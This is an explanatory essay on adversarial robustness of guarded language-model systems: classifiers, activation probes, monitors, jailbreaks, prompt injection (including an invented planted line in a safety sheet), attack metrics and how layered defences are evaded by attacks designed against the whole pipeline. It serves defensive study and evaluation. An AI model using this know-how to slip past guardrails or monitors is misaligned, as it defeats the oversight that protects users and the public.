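# Adversarial robustness of language-model defences: what it means for a whole guarded system

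## The parts of a guarded language-model system and the attacks on it

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail. It differs from ordinary reliability, which concerns the mistakes a system makes on the inputs people happen to send. Robustness has become a practical concern for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the most capable ones can give real help with breaking into computers or with dangerous biology. The companies that sell these models want to prevent such help while still offering everything else the models can do.

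Companies that build language models seldom release a model to the public without filters, monitors and rules around it. A guarded system is the model together with everything that stands between it and the user or the outside world, and a guardrail is a single protective component. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside automatic filters called classifiers. The difference between model and system matters when interpreting test results. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, the scores for resistance to misuse come from the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI states that they measure one layer.

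### One request on its way through

Suppose a school caretaker asks an assistant which cleaning products must never be stored on the same shelf, and wants it to look up the manufacturers' safety sheets and e-mail a summary to two colleagues. The request is harmless, but it touches on toxic gases, so a guardrail could easily mistake it for a harmful one. Designs differ between companies, and not every product has every part, but a request typically passes through the system as follows.

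The request first reaches an input classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden subjects. The classifier gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the request goes no further if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on the Fable models cover files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services as well as the user's message, so words the user never wrote can trigger a block. The user then usually gets a notice that the conversation has moved to a less capable Claude model, and the answer carries that model's name. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The system blocks a few requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, without giving a substitute answer.

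A request that passes goes to the main model, which its developer has trained to decline certain kinds of help. The model either answers or refuses in its own words. A refusal looks like any other reply, both to the user and to a program that calls the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, classes these refusals as standard text, whereas a classifier's block arrives with a machine-readable marker and the category of suspected harm. What a model refuses can also vary by customer. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary and applies it to accounts it rates as higher risk.

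While the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that works on these numbers instead of on the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are the weights and constant set by training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A probe's advantage is that it needs little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail design built at Anthropic, estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In Astra's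 higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern of activations makes the system stop sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The text then resumes or ends there, so the caretaker might notice only a pause.

An output classifier scores the reply piece by piece as the model generates it. It can miss replies that look harmless alone and are harmful only as answers to a particular question, so an exchange classifier evaluates the request and reply together. A block at this stage cuts the reply off partway through. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the turn that caused the block, because otherwise further refusals follow.

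Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so companies screen conversations in stages. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about the company's policy examines it and blocks high-risk replies. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their staged design alongside live traffic for a month, a probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges for a second check, and the system marked 5 for refusal.

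The caretaker's request also needs web search and e-mail, and a wrong step with these tools has effects outside the conversation. Some limits are simple rules, such as letting the assistant open web pages freely but requiring it to ask before it sends anything. When such a rule blocks an action, the user sees a confirmation box or a message that the action is unavailable. OpenAI adds a monitor that examines the conversation, Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end the session. In some products the user can review an explanation and decide whether to go on. The monitor runs while Astra works and does not hold each action for approval, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. It can also stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt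 such work, including some tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Account monitoring works on a longer timescale, using the record of an account's flagged activity to make a decision about the account. OpenAI explains in its analysis of cyber threats that this is needed because a user can assemble a harmful project from steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions, products or accounts. The company may respond with closer monitoring or stricter blocking, or invite the user to apply to a programme for vetted professionals. In more serious cases it suspends or bans the account. These blocks apply to the account rather than to a particular message, so the user loses a capability or can no longer log in.

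### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a system to give help that its rules forbid. A harmless example is a museum visitor who poses as a quiz's author to get the answers from a quiz assistant that isn't allowed to reveal them. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting text in material that the model will process, so that the model acts against the user's wishes. For example, one of the caretaker's safety sheets might contain a line telling AI systems to praise a certain brand of bleach, and the two colleagues would then receive an advertisement.

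Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, make the same distinction and also consider who is harmed. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm specific users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files. This difference affects which guardrails can help. Banning an account may stop a jailbreaker, but after a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim. An input classifier that checks only what the user typed will miss the injected instruction. Usage varies, however, and OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is a jailbreak if the terms are defined by who attacks whom.

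Jailbreaks also vary in reach. Some unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind because the attacker does not have to start again for each new task.

### Three rates and one threshold

Reports on guarded systems often give three rates, and an invented test can show how they relate. A tester writes 100 forbidden requests and tries each in ten different disguises, making 1,000 attacks. The tester also sends 10,000 harmless requests. A harm judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. In this test, the judge finds that every attack the system failed to stop drew a harmful answer. The tester repeats the test at three settings of the classifier's threshold.

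| Block when the score is above | Attacks stopped, of 1,000 | Forbidden requests answered at least once, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 996 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 980 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 900 | 45 | 5 |

The block rate is the share of a given set of attacks that the system stops. At the middle setting, the system stops 980 of 1,000 attacks, or 98 percent. The attack success rate is the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeds on 12 of 100 targets, or 12 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks. It blocks 50 of 10,000, or 0.5 percent.

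The block rate and the attack success rate do not add up to 100 percent, because the block rate is a share of attacks and the attack success rate is a share of requests. Twenty attacks got through, on twelve different requests. If the tester had tried one randomly chosen disguise per request, the expected success rate would have been 2 percent. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

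Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops 16 more attacks but blocks 350 more harmless requests. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 blocks 45 fewer harmless requests but lets 80 more attacks through. The classifier's scores are the same in all three rows. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error as long as some attacks score lower than some harmless requests.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model, accepting that users would be frustrated. In biology, it at first blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by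 about 85 percent. For that update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier on new data, rather than only moving the threshold. A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests can make fewer errors of one kind without a matching increase in the other. The company says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for what it now misses.

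A block rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. Researchers usually compare guardrails at a fixed false-positive rate. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) allowed their test systems to refuse 15 percent of harmless queries, a level they call impractically high for most applications and very favourable to the defender.

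### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

The block rate and the attack success rate both depend on who is attacking. A threat model specifies what attackers want, what they know, what they can see and what resources they have, and each of these changes what counts as a failure. OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so the company worries less about a single bad answer that gets past one layer. Someone who thinks one answer can be enough would have to judge the same system more harshly.

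Knowledge is mostly a question of access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of it:

- **Full knowledge of the weights.** The attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can calculate how any small change to the input would shift the output. Researchers call this white-box access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it for that model.
- **Access to scores.** The attacker can only send queries, but each one returns the model's probabilities as well as its answer, so a failed attempt still shows whether it came closer than the last.
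- **Final responses only.** The attacker gets the finished text or the bare verdict. A failed attempt gives away little beyond the fact that it failed.

An attacker on a guarded system may have a further kind of access that doesn't arise with a lone model, which is being able to tell which component blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues consider this access because an attacker who has it can work on the guardrails one at a time. Notices and markers that help honest users understand a block can also show an attacker which component produced it. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look alike whichever component produced them, though a company that does this gives its legitimate customers less of an explanation.

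The last item is the attack budget, meaning the queries, money, computing power or expert hours an attacker may use. Assumptions about it differ widely. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much harder it makes an attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, excludes attackers who retrain the model or write the opening of its reply, so its findings do not apply to them. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attack testing of Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under test. Much of OpenAI's internal testing also used the model's private reasoning and the text of the safeguard policies, neither of which outsiders can see.

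In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. The block rate for one technique isn't enough to call the system robust, because it doesn't measure how much better an attacker might do with another technique, better access or a larger budget.

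## Robustness of a model alone: the worst case over a set of inputs

Robustness got its technical meaning from research on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. From 2013 onwards, researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an altered picture that lies within a small distance of the original and that the classifier gets wrong.

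### Small changes to an image

To define robustness precisely, let S be the set of changes the attacker may make, and let δ be one of them. For images, a common choice of S lets the attacker move every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8. This limit stands in for the condition that the picture still looks the same to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that a limit of more than half the scale is too generous, because the attacker can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which fools any classifier.

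With x for a picture, y for its correct label and f for the classifier, there are two error rates to compare:

ordinary error = share of pictures with f(x) ≠ y

robust error = share of pictures for which some δ in S gives f(x + δ) ≠ y

Robust error counts a picture as an error if any allowed change makes the classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier labels it correctly under every other allowed change. Robust error is never lower than ordinary error, because the allowed changes include leaving the picture as it is.

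Mądry and colleagues built a training objective on the same idea:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, E is an average over pictures, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on each picture with an allowed change. The defender chooses the parameters that make the average of these losses as small as possible. In practice, the training program looks for a damaging change by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. It then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly. Researchers call this adversarial training.

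On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under an attack that took one step along the gradient, 50.0 percent with seven steps and 45.8 percent with twenty. Ordinary error is therefore 12.7 percent and robust error is at least 54.2 percent. Robust error may be higher, because an attack that fails on a picture does not prove that every allowed change would fail. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it kept ending at similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but accepted that isolated, more damaging changes might exist.

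### Average case and worst case

A model is robust in the worst case if no input in the attack search space succeeds. Suppose a threat model allows 1,000,000 different prompts for one forbidden request, and 10 of them succeed. A random prompt has a 0.001 percent chance of succeeding, and a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a success. But an attacker who can find one of the ten will always succeed if the model responds the same way each time. If the developer fixes nine of the ten, the average failure rate falls by 90 percent, but the model is still not robust in the worst case because one prompt still succeeds.

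Fixing the nine may still make the last one harder to find, but how much that helps depends on how attackers search, and they seldom search at random. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from a pool of known techniques, both at random and with expert guidance. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 (6 percent) worked as universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 (2 percent) on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations assembled from the same pool with expert guidance, 385 (77 percent) worked on Grok and 231 (46 percent) on Gemini.

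Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack than older ones. But they argue that this is mostly an improvement in the average case, and that the worst case has barely improved.

### Image defences that did not last

Many image defences did well because they were tested against weak attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which left the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. Some inserted a processing step that has no gradient, and others altered the picture at random. Changes to the picture that would make the network fail still existed, but the usual attacks could not find them.

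Athalye and colleagues replaced the obstructing steps with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, and averaged over the randomness where a defence used it. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and broke the seventh partly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy under attack. The paper also lists signs that an attack is too weak. One is that random guessing finds a damaging change that the gradient-based attack missed. Another is that the attack still fails on some pictures when the size of the change is unlimited, because every classifier should then fail.

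Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences and circumvented every one, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. A common mistake in these tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. Their own attacks needed no new technical tools, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive attacks always need tuning by hand.

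Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change outside its threat model, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The history also illustrates an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which a defender has to show that no attack can succeed while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

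### From pictures to prompts

The definition of robustness used for images assumes a limit on the attacker, a correct label for each picture and, usually, an output that does not vary. None of these assumptions holds for language models.

The first change for language models is that the limit on distance no longer applies. Rando and colleagues explain that image research needs this limit because the right answer depends on the picture. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A forbidden answer remains forbidden whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to consider only prompts close to some original. The set S becomes the whole attack search space, including role play, long conversations and encoded text. Some researchers think this makes the defender's task easier, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs regardless of context. Rando and colleagues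 answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Researchers could restore a limit, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but the cleaner measurements this allowed would cover only that kind of attack.

Without a correct label, a harm judge has to decide what counts as a mistake. The definition in *SoK* counts an attack as successful if

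Judge(R, q) = true

where q is the original forbidden request and R is the model's response to the prompt the attacker actually sent. The judge compares the response with q because rewriting may have hidden the attacker's purpose. The museum visitor from the earlier example might ask for a bedtime story in which an owl recites the quiz answers. The story is a perfectly good reply to that prompt, and a leak when compared with the original request. *SoK* is not consistent on this point, however, as its formula for the attack success rate gives the judge the rewritten prompt.

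The choice of judge can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful, which makes the model look weaker. A defence whose output filter is similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful responses. One check in *SoK* compares the automated judge's success rate with the rate found by humans. The two rates can match even when the judge is poor, since ten false alarms cancel out ten misses, so the survey also measures agreement on individual attempts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that researchers have no standard definition of a valid jailbreak. Robustness figures from different judges are therefore hard to compare.

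The third difference is randomness. A language model usually picks each token at random from weighted options, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that two models may both refuse a request while giving very different probabilities to harmful continuations. Let p(a, q) be the probability that the judge counts the response to attack a as a success for request q. If p is 1 percent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For this reason, the experiments in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* drew 100 responses for each combination of harmful behaviour and prompt template. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) separates a jailbreak's general strength from its success,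 which it defines as the highest judge score among the sampled responses.

A worst-case definition for language models needs a threshold, τ, for the probability at which an input counts as successful. A threshold of zero would be useless, because ordinary sampling gives almost any text some tiny probability. Any higher threshold leaves some risk, which grows with the number of times an attacker repeats the input.

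### Three versions of the definition

Let A be the attack search space and Q the set of forbidden requests. Researchers and companies use "robust" for at least three different claims, which apply to both a model alone and a guarded system.

| Claim | Written out | What refutes it | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful input exists | p(a, q) < τ for every a in A and every q in Q | One successful input | A proof that covers all of A |
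| No universal jailbreak exists | No attack method reaches τ on more than a share k of Q | One method that works across Q | A representative Q, a value for k, and an argument that covers all methods |
| None can be found within budget B | No attacker who spends at most B has more than a probability ε of finding one | An attacker who finds one reliably for less than B | A search at least as good as the attacker's, and a record of its cost |

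The first claim is the strongest because the other two follow from it for the same τ. The converse does not hold, since a model may have no universal jailbreak and still comply with every forbidden request when an attack is made for that request alone. The third claim can refer to any successful input or only to universal jailbreaks, and a developer has to specify which.

Attack tests can refute the first claim but never establish it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe a failed attack as an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed. A lower bound requires a proof, such as a robustness certificate. Their experiments show how loose the upper bound can be. The attacker had full access to three small open models and their defences, and tried 50 forbidden requests. In one comparison, a filter that rejects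 unnatural-looking text protected the model. An attack that ignored the filter succeeded 8 percent of the time. The same attack directed at the model and filter together succeeded 88 percent of the time, and 99.3 percent with up to five times as many search steps. The first attack alone would have led an evaluator to report 92 percent robustness, but the last showed that robustness was at most 0.7 percent.

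Defences that randomly alter the prompt did much better in the same study, keeping 62 to 88 percent of requests safe. Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness to be far lower, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means. Randomness had obstructed the attacker's search, as it did in some of the image defences of 2018.

The second claim tolerates some failures. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) justify this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues' guardrail design. They assume, as OpenAI's threat model for biology does, that severe harm takes help over many steps, and they add that non-experts cannot check the answers themselves. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a guarded Claude model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden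 questions, and a grader compared the detail with that of an unguarded model's answers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers at even half the unguarded model's level of detail, and nobody got more than six at a similar level. Getting six detailed answers would be a serious failure under the first claim but is compatible with the second. This early system also refused far more requests than later versions, which made the attackers' task harder.

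Timm and colleagues use a lower threshold, counting a jailbreak as "universal" if its success rate is above 75 percent in one domain. In July 2026 they found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they state that this does not guarantee security. They tested only attacks fixed in advance, not ones that adapt to the target's replies. A result like this covers only the attacks tried, so it cannot show that no universal jailbreak exists.

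A finite test can support the third claim most directly. In conventional computer security, the work factor is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure language models in the same way. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, both have a 100 percent attack success rate within ten attempts, despite a tenfold difference in effort. The paper therefore records the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded after each step, along with the average computation used so far.

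The result depends heavily on the choice of attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, a gradient-based attack needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request to reach 50 percent success, while an attack using ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. An estimate based only on the gradient-based attack would overstate the computation an attacker needs about seventeenfold. Operation counts are also an imperfect measure because they include running the target model. A larger model therefore looks harder to attack partly because it takes more computation to run. An attacker using a hosted service pays the provider's price, which the operation count doesn't measure.

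Attack effort is easier to interpret when measured in money or working time. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models that withstood the test, they give only a statistical lower bound, which applies to attackers who use the same method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how one of the second and third claims can hold without the other. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for biological misuse the expert time needed rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

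Researchers disagree about whether a defence that takes several hours to break should count as robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, rather than to achieve perfect robustness. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard, accepting that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, but not on a difficulty that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome in a day. A budget claim is useful to a company worried about attackers with little time or money, but it can suddenly stop holding once a jailbreak is published, because other attackers can then use it without spending time or money to find it.

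### Closer to computer security than to image robustness

For image models, algorithms that needed little computation found damaging changes far better than people could, although a person still had to adapt the code to each defence. The same methods work less well on language models than researchers first expected, because prompts consist of separate tokens and a gradient is a poor guide to which token to replace. One standard gradient-based attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens.

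People often do better than automated search. In the work that broke twelve published defences, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with an online competition that drew more than 500 participants. On a selected group of test cases, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets the combined successes of many people against those of one algorithm. Chen and colleagues also came close to 100 percent with automated search when they had full access to small models. Nasr and colleagues limit their conclusion to attacks as they stood in October 2025.

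Their comparison with computer security is based on this difference in how people find attacks. Security experts use software tools, but they usually design an attack by hand for one particular target. Testing a language-model defence requires the same work, without the clear definitions of success that image research had. A standard attack program is therefore a weak test of a language model, even if it would have been a fair first test of an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues want evaluators to give skilled people the details of the defence and time to break it. If those people fail, the evaluator has only failed "to prove that the defense is broken".

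## Robustness of the whole system: how layers combine

A company that cannot make its model robust may still make the guarded system robust by adding layers that catch what the model lets through. Security engineers call this defence in depth. McKenzie and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite it in their safety plans, although few researchers had designed attacks for layered systems. Testing a layered system with attacks designed for a lone model can make the layers look stronger than they are.

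### The guarded system as a single function

McKenzie and colleagues define a defence pipeline as a function that turns one system into another. It takes a model m, which answers a prompt q with a response m(q), and produces a guarded model G:

G(q) = m(q) if f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out

G(q) = an empty reply otherwise

Here f_in and f_out are the input and output classifiers' scores, and t_in and t_out are their thresholds. Like m, G takes text and returns text, so the harm judge and the three robustness claims apply to it without change. An exchange classifier would add a third condition, on q and m(q) together.

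A successful prompt has to meet three conditions at once. The input classifier passes it, the model gives a harmful answer, and the output classifier passes that answer. If F_in, F_model and F_out are the sets of prompts on which each layer fails in this way, then

successful attacks = F_in ∩ F_model ∩ F_out

where ∩ picks out the prompts that belong to all three sets. The system is robust in the worst case if these sets have no prompt in common, however large each one is.

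A system can be robust even if an attacker could defeat each of its layers alone. Suppose the museum's quiz assistant has an input classifier that recognises every question about the quiz except those written backwards, and an output classifier that recognises every leaked answer except those written backwards. The model answers backward questions, but always in ordinary writing. No answer gets out, because only backward questions reach the model and the output classifier catches every reply to them. If the museum then installs a newer model that copies the visitor's style of writing, backward questions get backward answers and the quiz leaks. Testing the classifiers alone would not reveal the problem, because neither has changed.

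### Three layers that each block 99 percent

High block rates for single layers can mislead about the whole system. Suppose a tester runs the same 10,000 attacks against each of three layers, and each layer misses 100 of them, or 1 percent. The number that would get past all three depends on how much the misses overlap.

| How the misses overlap | Attacks past all three layers, of 10,000 | Share |
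|---|---|---|
| No attack fools all three | 0 | 0% |
| Misses are independent | 0.01 (expected) | 0.0001% |
| Each later layer misses half of what reaches it | 25 | 0.25% |
| All three miss the same attacks | 100 | 1% |

Each row is compatible with the same three block rates. The joint rate can be zero because 300 misses fit easily among 10,000 attacks without overlapping. It cannot exceed 1 percent, because an attack that gets past all three layers must be among the 100 that any one of them misses. Between those limits, the separate rates settle nothing. The full calculation is

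P(all miss) = P(layer 1 misses) × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 did) × P(layer 3 misses, given that both did)

If three layers each miss 1 percent of attacks, multiplying those rates gives one attack in a million getting past all three. This assumes that attacks that fool one layer are no more likely than others to fool the next. If half of the attacks that fool one layer also fool the next, 0.25 percent get through, which is 2,500 times as many. A tester can measure the joint rate by recording each layer's verdict on every attack, or by attacking the complete system.

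Even the true joint rate describes only this list of 10,000 attacks. It does not limit how often an attacker who chooses the input can succeed, because they need only one prompt that gets past every layer.

If the other layers stay the same, adding a layer that can block requests by itself cannot create new successful attacks, but it can block more harmless requests. Three layers that each wrongly block 0.5 percent of harmless requests together block between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. A company with a fixed limit on false positives may therefore have to loosen its existing layers when it adds a new one, which may let through some attacks that those layers used to stop.

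### Why misses tend to coincide

The layers of a guarded system are rarely independent, because the attacker's text reaches all of them, directly or through the model's response. A disguise that hides the subject of a request from one classifier may well hide it from another. McKenzie and colleagues gave their output classifiers only the response because a classifier that reads the whole exchange also sees the attacker's words and might be fooled by the same disguise as the input classifier. However, a classifier that reads only the response lacks the context of the request.

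Guardrails may also share a base model or training data. Two of the classifiers McKenzie and colleagues tested start from the same open model, Gemma 2. Classifiers that learn from the same collections of known attacks will tend to miss the same attacks. Using different models and data helps, but doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In image research, pictures altered to fool one network often fool another with a different design and training data, a property called transferability.

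He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured this overlap for three detectors, programs that try to recognise and reject altered pictures. Two were trained, one on the pictures themselves and one on the image classifier's internal layers. The third used a statistical estimate of normal activations. The researchers made pictures to fool each detector and tried them on the other two. Pictures made to fool either trained detector also fooled the statistical one in 92 to 96 percent of cases, while pictures made to fool the statistical detector fooled the trained ones in only 18 to 21 percent. If misses were independent, an attack's success against one detector would not affect its chances of fooling another.

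There is also evidence that well-chosen layers can catch different attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online game made by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Entering the right password shows that a player has succeeded, so measuring success doesn't depend on an uncertain judgement of harm. The researchers compared three defences: a check for certain words, a separate model used to detect malicious behaviour, and a long set of instructions to the main model. When they resubmitted the last prompt of each session to each defence, only 14.5 percent of the attacks were blocked by all three.

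Every player who reached the combined level had already beaten the three defences one at a time, but only 2.9 to 6.4 percent beat them together, depending on the assistant's task. Many of the others may have stopped trying, so these figures don't measure worst-case robustness. The combination stopped most players, but it wasn't robust in the worst case because a few still beat it.

### Detectors and ensembles in image research

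By 2017, several research groups had turned from labelling altered pictures correctly to detecting and rejecting them, much as an input classifier rejects prompts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors and evaded all of them. One detector caught 98.5 percent of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the pictures were made without the detector in mind. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time and changed the pictures only about 10 percent more on average.

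Where the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the image classifier into one function and attacked that function, just as we can treat a guarded system as G. The attacker then searches for an image that both fools the classifier and evades the detector, rather than finding one that fools the classifier and hoping the detector misses it.

He and colleagues applied this approach to combinations of defences. When three detectors ran together and any one of them could reject a picture, the average change needed to fool the system rose by about 60 percent, from 0.11 to 0.18 on the researchers' scale, but a person still could not see it. They also defeated two defences whose parts were designed to complement each other. One of these, an ensemble of specialist classifiers, required changes 81 percent larger than a single network did, but the attack still succeeded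 on every picture. The combinations made attacks harder, but attacks had been so easy to begin with that the gain had little practical value. Nasr and colleagues later broke detectors for language models as well.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why a detector is no easy way out. A detector here is an image classifier that may also reject a picture. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered picture within ε, gives either the correct label or a rejection. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at half the distance:

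1. Give the picture to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and use that picture's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original picture by at most ε/2. The search in the second step must find a picture that the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. That picture is at most ε/2 from the altered one, and therefore at most ε from the original. At that distance, any label the detector gives is correct. The search would take far too long for the classifier to be practical. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make image classifiers more robust.

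Reviewers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. If a detector is 90 percent robust to changes of 8 on the 255-point colour scale, the theorem implies that a classifier can be 90 percent robust to changes of 4. The best known classifier at the time reached about 79 percent on the same small photographs. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. None of the detector papers reported such a breakthrough, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors completely.

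The proof needs a measure of distance and a correct label for each picture, so it does not apply directly to prompts. It is still a reason to be suspicious of a filter that seems to easily solve a problem the model's developers could not. The theorem doesn't consider one advantage of filters, that a company can retrain them without changing the main model.

### An attack designed for the layers

McKenzie and colleagues built their pipelines around Qwen3-14B, an open model, with one classifier before it and another after it. They compared six guard models. Four were published safety classifiers, and the other two were general models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, given instructions and a few worked examples. Each pipeline refused 15 percent of the harmless queries, which included many that models often refuse by mistake. The forbidden requests came from StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests on subjects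 from fraud to violence, and ClearHarm, which has weapons requests for which a compliant answer would have no innocent use. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the response the highest marks for being both specific and convincing.

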